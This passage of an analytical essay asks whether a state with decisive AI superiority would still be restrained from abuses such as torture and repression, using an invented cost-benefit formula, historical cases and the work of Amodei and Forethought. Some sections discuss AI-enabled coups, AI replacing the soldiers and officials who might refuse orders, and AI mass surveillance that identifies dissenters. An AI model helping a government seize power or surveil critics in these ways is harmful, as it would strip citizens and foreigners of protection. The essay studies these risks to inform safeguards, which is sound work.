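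In October 2019 the United States used its control of technology to punish the repression in Xinjiang, restricting sales of American technology to 28 Chinese organizations. The penalty was aimed at the technology of repression, and one of its targets was SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software. The company found other suppliers and investors, stayed in business, and raised about $740 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in December 2021.

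A state with decisive AI superiority would probably face such penalties only if its suppliers were willing to risk imposing them. The Netherlands and Taiwan depend on the United States for defense, so they would risk a great deal by withholding chips or machines over American treatment of prisoners. China could take that risk more easily, but it has little interest in defending prisoners' rights. The leading state might also use its AI to find substitutes or to build mines and factories at home faster, so this leverage could be temporary.

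### What allies could still refuse

Allies' refusals have hurt the United States most when it had no alternative, as with the CIA's secret prisons, and much less when it did, as with the Spanish bases in 2026.

AI would probably create more alternatives to allies' help. Long-range drones could replace aircraft that need nearby bases, software that intercepts and translates communications could replace an ally's intelligence, and robots could replace the troops that allies decline to send. But in 1957 American officials expected their dependence on foreign bases to diminish, and it has lasted nearly 70 more years. Predictions that technology is about to make allies unnecessary therefore deserve some suspicion.

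The leading state would also need other governments' consent to have suspects arrested on their territory, or to send inspectors to look for a laboratory making biological weapons, without violating their sovereignty. It could force its way in, but it might prefer to have their help, especially against dangers that could come from anywhere.

Finnemore argues that even a dominant state needs others to accept its power as legitimate, which suggests that a state with decisive AI superiority would too. Her argument depends on rule by force alone being expensive, as it was in Iraq. If machines could police a hostile population cheaply, the state would have less need for consent. No government has tried this on a foreign country, so consent could matter more or less than this reasoning suggests.

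### The price of refusing to sign

Governments have already begun to refuse standards for AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, while Britain said the text did not deal well enough with national security.

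The refusal seems to have harmed the United States very little. The United Arab Emirates signed the declaration and three months later agreed to build a huge data center campus with American companies. Japan and South Korea also signed and kept buying American AI chips.

In February 2026 a summit in Spain produced a declaration on the military use of AI that included a commitment to human responsibility for weapons. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. The United States and China did not, though both had supported a similar statement in 2023. The same month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel went ahead, but the vote did not oblige the United States to do anything.

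These cases are weak evidence about the effect of power, because the declarations were not binding. Britain is not an AI superpower, but it also suffered no obvious consequences for its refusal in Paris. Later, in New Delhi, the United States joined more than 80 other governments in endorsing a non-binding declaration, although the head of its delegation had just rejected global governance of AI. A better test would be a refusal that put something valuable at risk, such as access to a market or a supply of chips.

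### Fewer people to leak, more ways to look

Many abuses in the historical record became public because insiders such as Joseph Darby and Edward Snowden revealed them. A government that gives insiders' work to AI needs fewer people who know its secrets.

Exposure could become much less likely if fewer people knew about an abuse. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 63% with 100 people and less than 10% with 10. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes a similar point about spying, arguing that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems had replaced the people who hold important technical secrets.

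AI could also help find potential leakers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warns that a powerful system might read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. China built a much cruder system in Xinjiang. According to official documents leaked in 2019, it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to the camps. But that kind of surveillance still needed a lot of people (the region advertised around 100,000 security jobs in about a year), and it didn't prevent the leak of those documents.

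Relatives abroad would still notice when people disappeared, and outside monitors would also have better tools. A small campaign group could use AI to search satellite images, government contracts and videos that once took months to examine. It could use models that anyone can download, which are only a few months behind the best public ones, because spotting a new prison doesn't require the world's best model.

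A dominant state could interfere with those tools. In March 2025, for example, the United States briefly cut off the commercial satellite images it had been providing to Ukraine. Realistic fake videos would also make it easier for any government to deny real ones. I think the effect would vary by type of abuse. Killings in a city would still be hard to hide, but the torture of a few prisoners or a secret cyberattack might become much easier to hide.

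### Reworking the condition

In the first section's formula, p × (T + C + D + E) > B, an ordinary great power had an expected loss of 7.2 and a benefit of 10. With decisive AI superiority, third-party penalties (T) might fall to 0 and withheld cooperation (C) to 0.5. If domestic pressure (D) stays at 4, loss of esteem (E) at 1 and the chance of exposure (p) at 0.8, the result is

0.8 × (0 + 0.5 + 4 + 1) = 4.4

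The abuse continues, and it would continue even if exposure were certain, because the loss would then be only 5.5. Foreign penalties and refusals contribute 0.4 of the expected loss of 4.4, and domestic pressure and officials' wish for esteem contribute the other 4. The numbers are invented, but domestic pressure and the wish for esteem will account for most of the expected loss in any version in which outsiders lose their leverage.

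The next table keeps T at 0, C at 0.5 and B at 10, and changes the rest.

| Imagined state | p | D | E | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy whose voters care a little | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Democracy whose voters care a great deal | 0.8 | 12 | 1 | 10.8 |
| Democracy whose voters rally behind the government | 0.8 | −2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Autocracy that hides the abuse well | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

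Only the second state stops. In the third, exposure slightly helps the government, because it gains more support at home from foreign criticism than it loses elsewhere.

The benefit of abuse could change too. American officials turned to torture after September 11 partly because they feared another attack and did not know who was planning it. A state with excellent intelligence and no serious rivals might be less afraid and gain less from torture. But AI could also make repression easier, so a government might use it against people it would once have left alone. Past cases provide little evidence about which effect would be stronger.

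### Voters, soldiers and engineers

Domestic pressure has restrained the United States more reliably than foreign condemnation has, though it has protected foreigners unevenly. Voters and judges limited family separation at the border within weeks, but they have not stopped U.S. strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

Grant and Keohane offer one explanation for this difference. They distinguish a participation model of accountability, in which the people a decision affects should be able to hold the powerful to account, from a delegation model, in which that right belongs to the people who gave the powerful their authority. Elections follow the delegation model, so an American president answers to American voters even when all the victims are Yemenis. By inference, foreigners would still depend on the sympathy of a dominant democracy's voters, and they would have lost other ways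 to put pressure on its government.

Voters may become easier to ignore. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and argues that AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person. A general strike would have little effect if machines did most of the work. The report says this could happen in established democracies as well as autocracies, but only with AI far more capable than today's.

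Soldiers' refusals have sometimes decided whether a government could use force. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government replaced him, and other units carried out the massacre. Dissenters can therefore sometimes stop an abuse that requires human soldiers, but fully automated forces might remove that chance.

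The people who build AI can also refuse to support some government uses of it. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for software that analyzed drone footage. Other companies continued the project, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. A government with other suppliers can easily get around one company's refusal, but the refusal may influence the terms those suppliers ask for.

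Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which require several institutions to agree before the government acts. Human staff have been an informal check like this. If AI replaces them, a democracy would probably need to build the check into the AI or the law.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps with a legal panel able to switch them off. He would also ban their use inside the country. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to seize power. These measures would mainly protect citizens from their own government. They would help foreigners only if the courts or the AI systems enforced rules that cover foreigners, such as the American ban on torture.

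Autocracies start with less domestic pressure. Amodei writes that current autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI could remove this limit. Public anger can still influence the Chinese government, as it seems to have done over executions. But AI could let the government learn what angers people without allowing them to protest. The government could then fix the problems or silence those who complain, and neither would require listening to foreigners.

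Propaganda would weaken domestic pressure in both kinds of state. Amodei thinks an AI companion that has known someone for years could change most of their opinions. Nobody has demonstrated persuasion that powerful. The experiments on backlash suggest an easier method, which is to show people foreign criticism that makes them defensive. A government that knew who would react this way could target them much more precisely than the *People's Daily* can.

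### When a few people's standards decide

The last channel, officials' wish for esteem and their own standards, is the hardest to measure. The best evidence comes from officials such as Dulles and Rusk, who had doubts about using nuclear weapons. But they also had practical reasons for restraint, so we can't tell from the record how much their standards alone would have restrained them.

Decisive AI superiority would remove many of the practical reasons to care about foreign criticism. Officials who wanted foreigners' esteem would still want it, since only other people can give it. But they could more easily find esteem elsewhere, among supporters at home or a small circle of admirers. Losing esteem hurts only leaders who want their critics' good opinion, much as losing soft power, in Slaughter's account, hurts only governments that want coalitions.

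AI could also reduce the number of people whose standards affect what a state does. In the early 2000s, the Navy lawyer Alberto Mora and CIA interrogators could object to torture because the government needed people to do their jobs, though the interrogators had little success. If a president and a few advisers can act through AI systems, fewer officials will be able to resist them, whether the president is decent or cruel. This suggests that conduct would vary more from one leader to the next, as American drone policy already does.

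Developers could build some standards into the AI systems themselves. Forethought recommends that they require their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also warns that a head of state could press for systems that put his orders first. Built-in standards would not depend on foreign opinion once in place, but foreign and domestic opinion might still affect whether companies and legislatures adopt them.

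### Conditions set in advance

Sytsma's simulations suggest that the follower can do much more while the economic gap is small. Early action can delay or prevent dominance that comes from investment and wide use of AI, but if dominance comes from AI that rapidly improves itself, intervention generally has little effect once the process is under way. His model covers economic competition, not human rights. If it is roughly right, though, other countries would also do better to demand limits on abuse while the leader still needs them.

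Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and the machines to make them, and denies both to adversaries. Members would remain sovereign, defend each other and share AI's benefits, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the rewards of membership would eventually bring in the whole world. In effect, he would attach a human rights condition to something governments badly want.

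That could work well on a middle power that needs the coalition's chips. It is less clear how the coalition would discipline its strongest member, the state that would matter most here. He does not describe a way to suspend or expel it. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea kept essential parts of the supply chain, they could at least threaten to withhold them together, which would be less dangerous than acting alone. They would also have a selfish reason to keep that ability, because an ally that helps the leader become dominant may be the next to lose its influence. Forethought notes that if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

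In his January essay, Amodei also calls for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and suggests treating some large-scale surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. He concedes that international norms are out of favor. The nuclear taboo is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because it developed against the wishes of the strongest state. But the visible horror of Hiroshima and fear of retaliation helped create it. The harm from surveillance is harder to see, and governments of every kind already use it. A taboo on killing by fully autonomous weapons might be easier to establish, since people can see the bodies and armies still have human soldiers to compare the weapons with.
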